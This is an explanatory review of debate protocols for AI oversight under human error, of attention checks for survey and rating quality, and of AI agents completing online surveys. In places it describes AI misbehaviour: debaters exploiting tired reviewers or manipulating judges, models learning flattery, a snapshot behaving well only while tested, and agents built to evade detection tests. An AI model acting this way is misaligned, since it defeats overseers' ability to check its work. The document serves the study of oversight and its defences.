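If the assumption about people holds, the questions they answer wrongly make up at most ε of μ. Bob can then reject exactly those answers and supply the right ones, so a false claim that would have won only because of human errors loses. Bob can also reject correct answers, so Alice needs an argument that survives whichever answers he changes. Irving concludes that, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if such an argument exists.

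Some true claims also lose as a result. Suppose a claim depends on 99 questions, each about whether a particular research paper is sound and supports the claim. The questions are equally likely under μ, and ε is 5%, so Bob can overrule four of them.

| Alice's argument | Answers Bob has to change | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| All 99 papers support the claim, and it needs every one | 1 | Bob |
| 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, and it needs a majority | 1 | Bob |
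| 66 of the 99 papers support the claim, and it needs a majority | 17 | Alice |

The first argument fails because it can't tolerate wrong human answers, though it looks the strongest. In the discussion below its research agenda, UK AISI's team suggests that the method should report uncertainty when changing a share ε of the answers could flip the result. That seems better than declaring the claim false, but the developers still don't get an answer.

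Other researchers have reached similar requirements by different routes. The examples with 50 papers and two-thirds of the papers come from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. In its protocol, Bob wins immediately if he shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he picks one of her supporting answers at random for further debate. If Alice says that 66 papers support a claim when there is no majority, at least 17 of the 66 answers must be false, so a random pick finds a false one about a quarter of the time. Repeating the debate makes Bob very likely to catch the lie.

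Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) describe a method in *How to Avoid Debate* that needs only one AI system. They call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a share ε of the human answers change. In one version of the method, the AI system commits to a full list of questions and answers, and the developers compare a random sample with people's actual answers. If more than 5% of the listed answers are false reports, 59 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

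Both methods are better at stopping AI systems from lying about human answers than at dealing with human answers that are wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that earlier debate theory and Chen and colleagues' work treat human judgements as defining what is correct. If people give a wrong answer, comparing the AI system's list with what people say won't reveal the error. A robust computation would still tolerate a few wrong answers, but not the 60 out of 200 in the dishonest debater example. Chen and colleagues suggest making computations more robust by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote among several people. However, voting helps only if the errors are mostly independent, and rephrasing helps only if the new wording avoids the error.

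### Which questions count

The argument depends on the choice of μ, and Irving considers two candidates. One is a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally face. The other is the induced distribution of questions that trained debaters actually put to people. The two can be very different, as the 200-question example shows, so a small error rate on the first guarantees little about the second.

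With a natural distribution, it is easier to believe that people are rarely wrong, but Bob becomes too powerful. The 99 questions about research papers are a tiny fraction of everything people might be asked. Bob could overrule all 99 and stay far below the 5% limit, so Alice would lose even if every paper supported the claim.

Wei Dai raised a version of this problem in a comment on Irving's post. Suppose the debate is about whether a particular computer program ever stops running, and the oracle can answer this for any program. Bob could reject every answer relevant to that program, because those answers concern only a tiny share of all programs. Alice would then have little hope of winning unless she could prove the answer without the oracle. Irving replied about how to choose ε but didn't address this point.

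Bob's allowance is more reasonable with the induced distribution than with a broad μ, which leaves Alice almost no way to win. If μ covers just the 99 questions in this debate, 5% is four questions, as in the table. Developers can also observe this distribution by watching the trained debaters. But they then have to assume that people are right on 95% of the questions the debaters choose to ask them. This assumes away much of the problem, because debaters who have learned to exploit human error will make the assumption false.

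### The snapshot

Even with a suitable μ, Bob can't simply write down a classifier, because it has to give a verdict on every possible question, and there are about 10³⁰ questions that are just 100 bits long. Irving's solution borrows from cross-examination, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*, based on their 2019 work at OpenAI. Debaters in those experiments could win by using ambiguous language. Cross-examination lets a debater question a saved copy of the opponent, which makes it harder for the opponent to change the meaning of a term halfway through the debate.

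In Irving's version, the saved copy does the work of the classifier:

1. The debate starts with a question.
2. The developers save a copy of Bob at that moment, called Cliff.
3. They draw random questions from μ and ask Cliff whether to reject people's answers to them. If Cliff rejects too many, Bob has broken the limit.
4. Alice and Bob debate. When the debate consults a person, Cliff decides whether to reject the answer, and Bob supplies a replacement if so.

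The developers reset Cliff after every question so that a verdict can't depend on earlier questions. Otherwise, Cliff could behave well during the test and then reject whatever answers turned out to help Alice. With a limit of 1%, the developers would expect at most about ten rejections in 1,000 random questions. A Cliff that rejected 3% would produce about 30, so cheating on that scale would be easy to spot. Alice and Bob join the debate after the snapshot, so they can take account of what Cliff will do.

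The weakness, as Irving points out, is that Cliff has to know before the debate starts which human answers will need rejecting. A debate can pass through many levels of argument before it reaches a question for a person, and Cliff would have to think them all through in advance. It might be possible to build Cliff gradually as the debate proceeds, but different branches of an argument can ask overlapping questions, so the developers can't simply give each branch its own share of the allowance. Irving isn't sure how to solve this. He is also unsure how much of the result holds when the debaters have limited computing power, as real ones do. The proposal is a sketch of how a debate method could tolerate human error and isn't ready to use.

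### Modelling human error instead of bounding it

A single number like ε leaves out most of what people know about human error. In another comment on the post, RogerDearnaley argues that people make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed, stressed or being manipulated, and that their skill and the task's difficulty also matter. Some of these factors cause mostly random errors, while manipulation can cause very predictable ones. Dearnaley thinks anyone who builds a system on human feedback should learn these patterns and correct for them.

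Suppose reviewers are wrong on 1% of questions when rested and 5% when tired, and they answer a third of the questions while tired. Their overall error rate is 2.3%. If the developers use only answers from rested reviewers, they can set ε at 1% instead, so Bob can overrule less than half as many answers and more true claims survive. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists ways to get the information this requires, such as tracking how often reviewers accept an AI system's work as they tire, or using gold questions, in the form of known errors planted in the work, to see whether reviewers catch them. It also suggests moving people between tasks before they tire.

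Manipulation is harder to measure. *Can we trust the judge*, an untested proposal posted online, would have debate judges rate each step of an argument and score how well they tell true steps from false ones:

d′ = z(share of true steps accepted) − z(share of false steps accepted)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 85% becomes 1.04. A judge who accepts 85% of true steps and 15% of false ones has a d′ of 2.07. If a debater words the false steps to exploit a known bias and the same judge then accepts half of them, d′ falls to 1.04. A third AI system would warn the judge about such steps or block them. But computing d′ requires knowing which steps are true.

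*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies the same idea to training. Normally, a model learns to flatter people if flattery earns it high ratings. In this method, the developers give the model a description of the evaluator during training, including the evaluator's weaknesses. When the model is in use, they describe an ideal evaluator instead and hope that the model stops flattering. This can work only for weaknesses that the developers know about and can describe.

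Models of human error can also be wrong. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) builds reviewers' fatigue into a model of human oversight of AI agents, but assumes the shape of the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to data from real people. Dearnaley would like AI systems to study human error, but acknowledges that they would already have to be aligned enough to want to do this honestly.

There is also no sharp line between random and systematic error. A commenter on UK AISI's agenda asked which errors would not be systematic under a detailed enough model of people. A tired reviewer's slips look random to the developer, but an AI system that can tell when the reviewer is tired could save its weakest arguments until then. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests watching for signs of this, such as an AI system's output becoming more confident or easier to skim as its user tires.

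The two approaches are compatible. Irving intends ε for errors whose location nobody knows, and expects developers to deal with known errors by other means. A better model of human error lets them use a smaller ε. But a model built from past mistakes may not cover the mistakes that a debater discovers during training, so they still need some bound.

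## Does failing an attention check show that a person answers carelessly?

The case for testing raters depends on attention checks picking out careless people, which they do only if people who fail a check give worse answers elsewhere than people who pass. But someone who fails by skimming one block of instructions may answer everything else carefully, and someone who passes by clicking "Slightly disagree" when told to may then stop reading. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, which usually have no answer key, so researchers have to judge answer quality by indirect signs.

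### How much a failed check predicts

Lundmark and colleagues tested this with experiments from four university laboratories. The laboratories had discovered 20 new effects, such as a change in wording that shifts people's answers, and repeated each experiment five times on online panels between 2015 and 2019. Each study included an attention check after the experiment. One laboratory had deleted the data of everyone who failed the check, which left 66 usable studies with 194,433 respondents, 40% of whom failed. If the people who failed had paid no attention, the experiments should have had no effect on them.

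| Respondents | Average effect | Studies with a significant effect (of 66) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.05 | 57 |
| Passed the check | 0.06 | 57 |
| Failed the check | 0.02 | 22, plus 5 in the wrong direction |

So failing does predict a smaller effect, but the people who failed were not all ignoring the material. Their average effect was about a third of that among people who passed. This could happen if a third of them responded normally and the rest not at all, or if they all read with partial attention.

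Excluding the people who failed also didn't make the effects easier to detect. Losing 40% of a sample widens the margin of error by about 29% (1/√0.6 = 1.29), while the average effect grew by only about a fifth. After the exclusions, the results of two studies became significant and those of two others stopped being significant.

The results varied a lot with the type of check. The figures below show how much larger the experimental effect was among people who passed:

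| Type of check | Difference in effect |
|---|---|
| Manipulation check (what did you just read?) | 0.08 |
| Direct instruction ("select Slightly disagree") | 0.04 |
| Seriousness check (should we use your data?) | 0.02, not significant |
| Hidden instruction | 0.00 |

The hidden-instruction check, the type Oppenheimer and colleagues used in their soda experiment, predicted nothing. The evidence for it in that experiment was also weak. In Lundmark and colleagues' comparison, different studies used different checks, so some of the gap between types may come from the studies themselves. The manipulation check also has a built-in advantage, because the people who can say which version they read are the people that version could have affected. But a client wants an attention check to measure whether someone has read the material.

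Another problem is that an experiment may affect who passes a check that comes after it. *Analyze the Attentive and Bypass Bias* avoids this by showing everyone the same short policy passage before the experiment and asking factual questions about it. People who did well on these questions showed stronger effects in the experiments that followed, and the questions predicted the strength of the effects slightly better than rival measures did.

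Who gets excluded also depends on which check a researcher uses. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) re-examines a survey that gave every respondent four checks, disguised as questions about favourite colours, current feelings, websites and political interest. The pass rates differed, and passing one check was only modestly correlated with passing another.

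Studies also disagree about which type is best. *Learning to Pay Attention* (2026) trained models to spot unusual patterns in survey answers and compared the results with people's attention checks. Strict instructions matched the patterns better than comprehension questions did, the reverse of what Lundmark and colleagues' results would suggest. Even with one of the most informative checks, when one person had failed and another had passed, the model picked the right person as the one who failed only 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two studies measure carelessness differently, so both results may be correct for the measure used.

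### Questions about things nobody has done

Passing an attention check can be even weaker evidence about a respondent than failing one. Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, studied more than 60,000 interviews for the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They counted respondents as bogus if they took the survey more than once, said they lived outside the United States, gave several irrelevant written answers or approved of everything. Of these bogus respondents, 84% passed an ordinary attention check that required them to choose "Silver", and 87% passed a check for answering too fast.

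*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes three other methods that Pew tried in a survey of 11,114 US adults in November 2024. The first used trap questions about four experiences that practically nobody has had: using Fizzypress, a social media platform that doesn't exist; receiving payments in 2023 from an agency that closed in 1920; visiting the International Space Station; and serving on a Polar-class icebreaker. Pew excluded anyone who answered "yes" to at least one. The second method was a commercial prescreening service that asks a few questions and inspects the respondent's device and connection. For the third, people gave their names and addresses, and Pew kept only the people it could find in a national database of voters.

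Nobody knew which respondents were really bogus, so Mercer compared signs of bad data before and after each method:

| Method | Removed | Said "yes" to 10 or more of 15 questions | Problematic written answers | Average order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7% | 12% | 7 points |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 7% | 3 points |
| Prescreening | 48% | 2% | 5% | 4 points |
| Voter file matching | 64% | 12% | about 12% | 9 points |

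The order effect is how much an option's share of answers rises when it appears at the top of the list instead of the bottom. Attentive people should choose the same answer either way.

Yes-saying fell partly because the trap questions remove people for saying "yes". Prescreening has the same advantage on both of the first two measures, because it tests for yes-saying and includes a written answer. The order effect is a fairer test, and the trap questions cut it by more than half while removing far fewer people than prescreening.

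An ordinary check includes the right answer in its wording, so anyone who reads it and wants the payment can pass. Many bogus respondents do read the questions, looking for answers that will qualify them for a survey or please whoever is paying, and "yes" often looks like the safest choice. The trap questions did better than ordinary checks because "yes" is the wrong answer to them. They also catch most people who answer at random, since only one in 16 such people would say "no" four times in a row. But the comparison with ordinary checks uses results from two different surveys, so it doesn't show exactly how much better the trap questions are.

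Voter file matching went wrong because it tested whether people were willing to be identified, and it is normal to refuse to give one's address. About half the sample refused, and only 3% of those people said "yes" to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Requiring an address therefore threw out the better half of the data. Among the people Pew then found in the database, the share of yes-sayers was still 12%, presumably because some bogus respondents gave details good enough to match, possibly someone else's.

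### Honest people lost and samples changed

Any screen removes some honest people, and they are hard to count. Of the respondents who failed Pew's trap questions, 57% also gave a problematic written answer or said "yes" at least ten times. Of those flagged by voter file matching, 11% did. Some of the other 43% who failed the trap questions may have misread a question or clicked the wrong button, but they aren't all honest, because a bogus respondent can avoid both of the other signs.

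Curran and Hauser looked for false positives by having people talk through their answers to impossible-sounding statements. People had good reasons for "wrong" answers much more often on some statements than on others. Statements that researchers had designed as checks worked better than those borrowed from other questionnaires or made up for the occasion, so a client who invents a check should probably test it on people known to be careful.

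Another safeguard is to look at the person's other work before removing them. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a collection of safety ratings for AI-generated images, used five completely harmless images and prompts as checks. Reviewers read through the submissions of every rater its tests flagged, and could excuse a mistake on a check if, for example, the rater had chosen "Unsure" or explained the answer in a comment. Any check is weak if the right answer is also the easiest one to give, and here someone who clicked "Not harmful" every time would pass all five. The tests therefore also flagged raters who chose that option very often.

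Sometimes people fail an attention check because of a problem with the task. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowdworkers passed a check designed to be simple and visible, even though the researchers had screened participants, run several pilots and offered a bonus for passing. The researchers concluded that crowdworkers were unsuitable for judging long texts. When three-quarters of people fail a check, a client has reason to shorten the task or find different raters rather than just keep those who passed.

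Excluding people who fail can also change the makeup of the sample. Blatte and Schaffner (*Surviving the screens*, 2026) cite evidence that young, Black, male and less educated respondents fail attention checks more often. They also describe a climate change survey in which nearly 58% of people failed a hidden-instruction check. Those who failed differed from the main sample in five attitudes, so excluding them would have changed the survey's results on public opinion.

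But a change in the sample doesn't always make it worse. Pew's trap questions flagged Hispanic respondents more often than white ones, by 22 percentage points. Mercer thinks many of the flagged people weren't Hispanic, because bogus respondents claim to belong to groups that researchers are keen to recruit. The totals alone don't show whether a screen removed impostors or real members of a minority.

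Removing bogus respondents can make a survey's result less accurate. Before screening, Pew's sample had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris at 48% each, close to the true result of 50% for Trump and 48% for Harris. Harris led by 3 points with trap questions as the screen, by 6 points with prescreening and by 7 points with voter file matching. The honest respondents apparently included too many Harris voters, and the bogus respondents had hidden this because they tended to say they had voted for the winner.

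### When removing careless people is a mistake

The psychologist Taym Alsalti objects to the standard advice to remove careless respondents once they are identified. *Controlling for careless responding requires causal justification* (Alsalti, 2025) argues that whether to remove them should depend on what causes the carelessness and what it affects.

Removal is right if carelessness distorts both measures a researcher wants to compare. Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues (2023), in *Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures*, give an example from psychiatry. Most people have few symptoms, so someone who ticks boxes at random on a symptom questionnaire will seem unusually ill. The same person will probably do badly on a computer task. With enough such people in the sample, the illness will seem to affect performance on the task even if it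 doesn't. *Careless Responding* argues that such false or inflated findings are common in psychology and that most researchers underestimate them.

Removing raters who fail the check is a mistake if carelessness is part of the effect under study. Suppose a client wants to know whether longer instructions make raters more accurate. With the short version, 10% of raters stop reading and guess, and the others are right 85% of the time. With the long version, attentive raters are right 87% of the time, but the instructions are so dull that 30% of raters stop reading and guess.

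| Instructions | Accuracy of attentive raters | Accuracy of all raters |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 85% | 81.5% |
| Long | 87% | 75.9% |

A client who first removes everyone who failed an attention check will see only the middle column and choose the long version, even though it makes the work worse. In Alsalti's terms, carelessness is a mediator here, because the instructions affect accuracy partly by making people careless.

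Removing raters who fail a check can also create a pattern that wasn't there. Suppose half of a client's raters are new and half are experienced, and half of each group are strict about what counts as harmful. The check is a mildly rude reply that the client considers harmless, and only raters who are both new and strict mark it as harmful. After the client removes them, all the remaining new raters are lenient, while half of the experienced ones are still strict. The client will wrongly conclude that experience makes people stricter. Experience and strictness both influence whether a rater fails the check, which makes failing it a collider. Selecting people by a collider makes unrelated things look related.

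*On the Statistical Analysis of Studies With Attention Checks* points out that exclusion can bias even randomised experiments if anything, such as interest in the topic, affects both people's attention and the outcome. It describes this as likely in many studies and recommends measuring those factors and adjusting for them. This is easier to justify than simply excluding people, but it works only for factors the researcher has thought of.

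Excluding respondents does often improve the data. Pew's trap questions and prescreening improved all three of its measures of data quality, and Mercer concludes that removing bogus respondents lowers error on most measures, despite the results for the vote estimates. This doesn't contradict Alsalti, who accepts that removal is sometimes right. Removal is easiest to justify in cases of fraud. A person who claims to have visited the space station probably gave false answers to the other questions too, so the client loses little by dropping them. The objection to removal is strongest for people who were trying but lost concentration, since the task itself may have caused the lapse and their remaining answers are worth keeping.

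### From surveys to rating work

A survey is about the people who answer it, while a rater's answer is usually about the item, so changing the sample matters much less when items have right answers. If the question is whether a proof contains an error, the remaining raters can be older or better educated than the ones the client removed, as long as they can find the error. Changing the sample still matters for preference data, because the model learns the tastes of the raters who are left. Removing raters can also change the verdicts a good deal, as it did when Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent ones.

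Raters also answer many more items than survey respondents do. Surveys usually have too few checks to show whether a person was careless throughout or briefly lost concentration. Blatte and Schaffner looked for people who contradicted themselves in a large US election survey, for example by supporting both an increase and a decrease in the number of police. After the polling firm had removed people who rushed, skipped too many questions or wrote nonsense, 5–6% of the remaining people contradicted themselves on each of two such pairs of questions, but only about 2% did so on both.

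Of the people who contradicted themselves by supporting both policies in one pair, 33–40% also did so in the other. Lasting carelessness could produce this result, so it doesn't show that most of them lapsed just once. Someone who answered at random throughout would support both policies in a pair a quarter of the time, and someone who gave every policy in a list the same answer would do so half the time. The observed rate falls between these two figures.

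With raters, a client can see lapses as they happen. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), 2,571 people each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, and after every 20 they saw an obvious one as a check. The researchers removed 14 people who scored below 75% on the checks. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) used the answer key for the same data to track each person's accuracy through the session, and found 18 people whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first half and the second. Other people stayed accurate on the same images, so harder images weren't the cause.

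Nine of the 18 had passed the attention checks. One was accurate for about 100 images, dropped to around 15% accuracy for the next 20 or so, and then recovered, failing only one check out of ten. Another was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse, passing only six checks and falling below the threshold. A single check in the first half of the session would almost certainly not have detected either lapse.

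The 75% pass mark makes this worse, because a rater can miss two of the ten checks, ignoring about 40 of the 200 images, and still pass. Many projects also space their checks more widely. The main round of *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* had about three checks per hundred comments, and all six annotators passed every one. If checks were evenly spaced at that rate, a lapse of 20 comments would include no check about 40% of the time.

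A client can learn more from when a rater misses checks than from how many they miss. If a careful rater misses 2% of obvious checks by accident, the chance of missing two in a row somewhere in a set of ten is under 0.4%. Two consecutive misses are therefore good evidence of a lapse. The client can discard the answers from that stretch and keep the rest, which loses much less honest work than removing the person. After a single miss, the software could immediately add a few more checks to see whether the rater is still paying attention.

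A rater's ordinary answers can also suggest carelessness. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators through successive batches of text. Two of them increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, and long runs became more common in the late batches where agreement fell most steeply. This is weak evidence because there were only three annotators, and a run of identical labels can be correct, but checking for runs requires no extra questions.

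Most raters don't necessarily get worse over time, though. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) studied workers who had each completed at least 100 tasks describing images, writing questions about them or checking other people's answers. Over weeks or months, their average accuracy changed by about one percentage point. The quality of a worker's first five tasks predicted the quality of their last tenth of tasks with an average error of 3.4 points. Hata and colleagues suggest using fewer checks for workers who have proved reliable.

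Those five tasks involved much more work than five attention checks. Five checking tasks, for example, contained 250 real judgements, 50 in each. The study also followed people who chose to stay, and averages over weeks hide a lapse of a few minutes. In the photograph study, too, only 18 of 2,571 people got much worse, in sessions that took about 15 minutes on average. A client could reasonably judge a rater's general quality from a good sample of early work, then keep running a few checks to find when that rater stops concentrating.

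## Can checks be passed without doing the work?

A rater can pass an attention check or a set of gold questions without doing the work. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020) showed in *Adversarial attacks on crowdsourcing quality control* that workers can learn to recognise gold questions that a client reuses. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood reported that an AI agent, a program that can operate a web browser by itself, had passed 99.8% of attention checks.

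Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Westwood calls AI a potential existential threat to online surveys, while researchers at the recruitment platforms, and some academics who work with them, reply that careless and dishonest people do far more damage. Clients can keep using checks to find careless raters if AI use is rare, but if it is common, a perfect score shows only that the rater had access to a good chatbot.

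Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, complain that the debate mixes up three situations. A person may do the task but ask a chatbot for help with some of the answers. A person may give an AI agent a survey link and let it complete the whole survey. Or agents may have their own accounts on a recruitment platform and find and complete work without human involvement. Westwood showed that an agent can complete a survey when someone gives it the link, which is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform for months.

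### People who ask a chatbot for help

Most estimates of chatbot use rely on what people admit or on detection software. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, instead used the chat histories and Prolific work records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least once a week. They looked for messages sent between the start and end of each task, and an AI model judged whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of the work the study required. The model agreed with a researcher on 88% of the 100 tasks that the researcher also judged by hand.

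The records covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had helped with 7,100 of them, or 1%, and the rate did not detectably rise over the period.

Most of the workers (68%) had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but 21 people (5%) accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Without them, only 0.4% of submissions would have been assisted. Sehgal and colleagues' figures imply that even these 21 had help with only about 5.5% of their own submissions. Workers also tended to ask about particular answers, and 40% of the assisted submissions involved only one exchange with ChatGPT.

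Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions for payment, compared with 99.7% of the others. They even paid for all 60 AI-assisted submissions to studies whose instructions clearly banned AI.

Fifty-three percent of the assisted submissions involved a choice, a rating or another fixed-format answer. Prolific's detector for chatbot use covers only free text. This gap matters more to AI developers than to most survey researchers, because raters who compare AI answers mostly choose between them and score them.

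The true rate on Prolific could be higher or lower than 1%. Three-quarters of the 408 used another AI service more than once a month, and Sehgal and colleagues didn't have those histories. But they studied only regular ChatGPT users, who presumably use it for work more than other people do. Some of the help may also have been allowed, since the rules of most of the studies were unknown.

Asking people directly would have missed much of this AI use. In a separate survey of Prolific workers, 11% of those asked directly said they had used AI to help complete a study. Other workers only had to say how many statements on a list were true of them, so nobody could tell whether they had admitted to using AI. This method gave an estimate of 14%, which is not significantly higher. But about 63% of the people surveyed used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of those had used it on a study, as in the group with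 chat histories, both estimates should have been at least 43%. Some of those surveyed may have forgotten a single use, or had fewer opportunities than the 408, who averaged more than 1,700 submissions each.

### Why other estimates are higher

Several studies have found far more AI use than this, partly because they looked at tasks where people are more tempted to use it. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, estimated that about 30% of workers used a language model to summarise a text. Asking workers not to use one, and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. In a pilot study on Prolific, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, found that 45% of people copied or pasted something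 on a page with an open-ended question. This is a rough upper limit on AI use, because people also copy text for innocent reasons.

A high rate on one demanding task can coexist with a 1% rate across all kinds of studies. Sehgal and colleagues also found that help was more common in longer and better-paid tasks. A rater who has to read two long AI answers and write a justification is probably more tempted to get help than the average survey respondent, so AI developers shouldn't assume the 1% figure applies to their own projects.

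Suspected AI use can also differ widely between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) in the summer of 2025. They suspected AI use when someone copied the survey's text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted something for every open-ended question, or admitted using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of people on Prolific and 84% on MTurk. The Prolific figure is only four of the 50 people there, but the gap is far too large to be chance. Everyone in both groups had an approval rating above 98%, which is weak evidence of reliability if clients approve nearly everything.

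When Xu and Malkin asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they detected no AI use. The drop from four people to none could easily be luck, but the request takes little effort to add. Disabling copy and paste on MTurk was less successful. They estimated that at least 27% of participants may still have used AI, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question.

### Whether AI users pass the checks

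Evidence conflicts on whether raters can pass checks without doing the work. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, recorded the keystrokes of 928 people on Prolific and found that about 9% submitted text they couldn't have typed. These people did better than the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. With a gap of 1.5 standard deviations, the average cheater would beat about 93% of honest participants, so a client who ranked people by their gold-question scores would put the cheaters near the top.

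Xu and Malkin found the opposite. Only 67% of the people they suspected passed a multiple-choice comprehension question, compared with 91% of the rest, even though all three chatbots they tried answered it correctly. They think some people used a chatbot for the writing and clicked carelessly through everything else.

So a check can catch AI users on questions they don't think are worth giving to a chatbot. This is a problem for gold questions, because they are supposed to look exactly like the real items, and a rater who asks a chatbot about those will also ask it about the gold ones. A simple attention check might work better, but only if the rater doesn't give that to the chatbot too. Checking for speed is unlikely to help, since the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took a median of ten minutes, compared with six for the others (the difference was not statistically significant).

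### Agents that do the whole task

A person can hand the whole task to an AI agent instead of choosing which questions to get help with. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and used a tool that checks whether a program is controlling the browser. The tool flagged 11–16% of respondents on MTurk and 1% or fewer on every other platform.

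Gordon and colleagues concluded that most of the flagged respondents on MTurk were crude scripted bots, which have existed for decades, and probably not modern AI agents. The flagged respondents gave inconsistent answers and showed poor comprehension, while the AI agents that the team tested on the survey beat humans on nearly every measure. Differences in the quality of human respondents mattered several times more than agents or chatbot use. Platforms that recruit and manage their own members did best, and marketplaces that pass on respondents from other companies did worst.

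Prolific has an obvious interest in the study's results, though that doesn't make them wrong. It paid for the study, built the detection tool, and is one of the platforms that manage their own members. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, two of the authors work for Prolific and a third used to advise it, while the others said Prolific had not paid them. In an open letter, *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026), Prolific's chief executive uses the results to argue that platforms like Prolific are cheaper in the end, at $8.26 per good respondent compared with $74.43 on marketplaces.

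A university team has since done a similar study and published its data and materials. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 tests for AI agents on several agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Only five tests were useful. On the other seven, either agents rarely failed or too many people did.

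The best test flagged suspicious pasting and typing that was too fast, too even or had too few keystrokes for the length of the answer. Another, a "reverse shibboleth", tested for knowledge that AI systems have and most people lack. Two others hid instructions in transparent text that only software would read. The last was reCAPTCHA, a service that scores how likely a visitor is to be a program.

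| Source of respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed at least one of the five |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 37.0% | 41.0% |

These failure rates are not the share of agents, because some people fail too. If the tests catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of people, the share of agents on Prolific is

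(6.0 − 2.4) / (100 − 2.4) ≈ 3.7%

The same calculation gives about 18% for the Qualtrics panel and 40% for MTurk. Even these figures are probably too high, because the people in the comparison group had a research assistant with them. People at home can look things up or paste text from a chatbot, and would then fail the tests without having used an agent.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues refer only to "potential AI", and the failure rate they found on Prolific was not significantly different from that of the people tested in person. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026), a commentary on the study, therefore goes too far in describing the results as significant penetration by AI bots on all the major platforms. Both the study and Gordon's found that MTurk was much the worst and that agents were uncommon on Prolific. The results differ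 more for the platforms in between, where Gordon and colleagues found almost no agents. People pasting from chatbots could account for much of the difference.

### Arguments over the evidence

Each side says it can't check the other's work. Rothschild and colleagues object that Westwood withheld the code for his agent, so nobody can repeat his tests. A later paper by Westwood and Samuel Frederick estimated AI use on one platform from typing speed and pasting. Rothschild and colleagues say that paper provided neither the survey nor the details of its sampling and analysis. They also suspect that its estimate is too high because the survey included nothing to discourage AI use. Rothschild and colleagues also have an interest in the dispute, since one of them works for Prolific and Rothschild used to advise the company. The journal that published Westwood's papers rejected their reply.

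Westwood told Retraction Watch that nobody can verify the study by Gordon and colleagues, because Prolific hasn't given outside researchers access to its detection tool. In Prolific's own test, the tool identified all 125 surveys completed by agents and flagged no humans. But only five agents were tested, each taking the survey 25 times. The result is good evidence that the tool catches those five agents, but much weaker evidence that it would catch agents built differently.

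Prolific says in *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* that revealing all its checks would help people get round them. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues found evidence for this when they asked independent experts to build agents that could evade their tests. Six agents built without knowledge of the tests failed every time, but one built with full knowledge of them, and the chance to practise on the survey, got past every test it attempted. (It didn't try to evade reCAPTCHA, because that would have broken web browsers' terms of use.) Secrecy makes a detector work better, but it also means clients have to take the seller's word for how well it works.

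A secret tool can be tested without either side publishing its code. In *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, Andrew Gordon of Prolific invites Westwood to run his agent against the company's checks. Prolific's guarantee is less informative, because the company refunds clients twice the cost of an agent's submission only if its own tool flags it. Prolific pays nothing for agents that the tool misses.

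Rothschild and colleagues are right that nobody has shown agents operating undetected on a well-run platform. Westwood is right that keeping them out depends on circumstances that could change. The agent that evaded the tests cost $6.23 per survey to run, while participants earned $1. Tchernichovski and Jacoby don't find this gap reassuring, because the cost of AI agents has been falling fast. It is even less reassuring for expert rating work. People took about eight minutes to complete the survey, and a specialist paid $50 an hour would earn almost $7 in that time, so the same agent could already make a profit at that rate.

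### What different kinds of detection catch

Attention checks are a poor way to find agents. Prolific compared them with other methods on the same 125 agent runs and 125 people, and reported the results in Gordon (2026), *Authenticity checks*:

| Method | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% |
| Consistency between answers | 30% | 15% |
| Reverse shibboleths | 47% | 31% |
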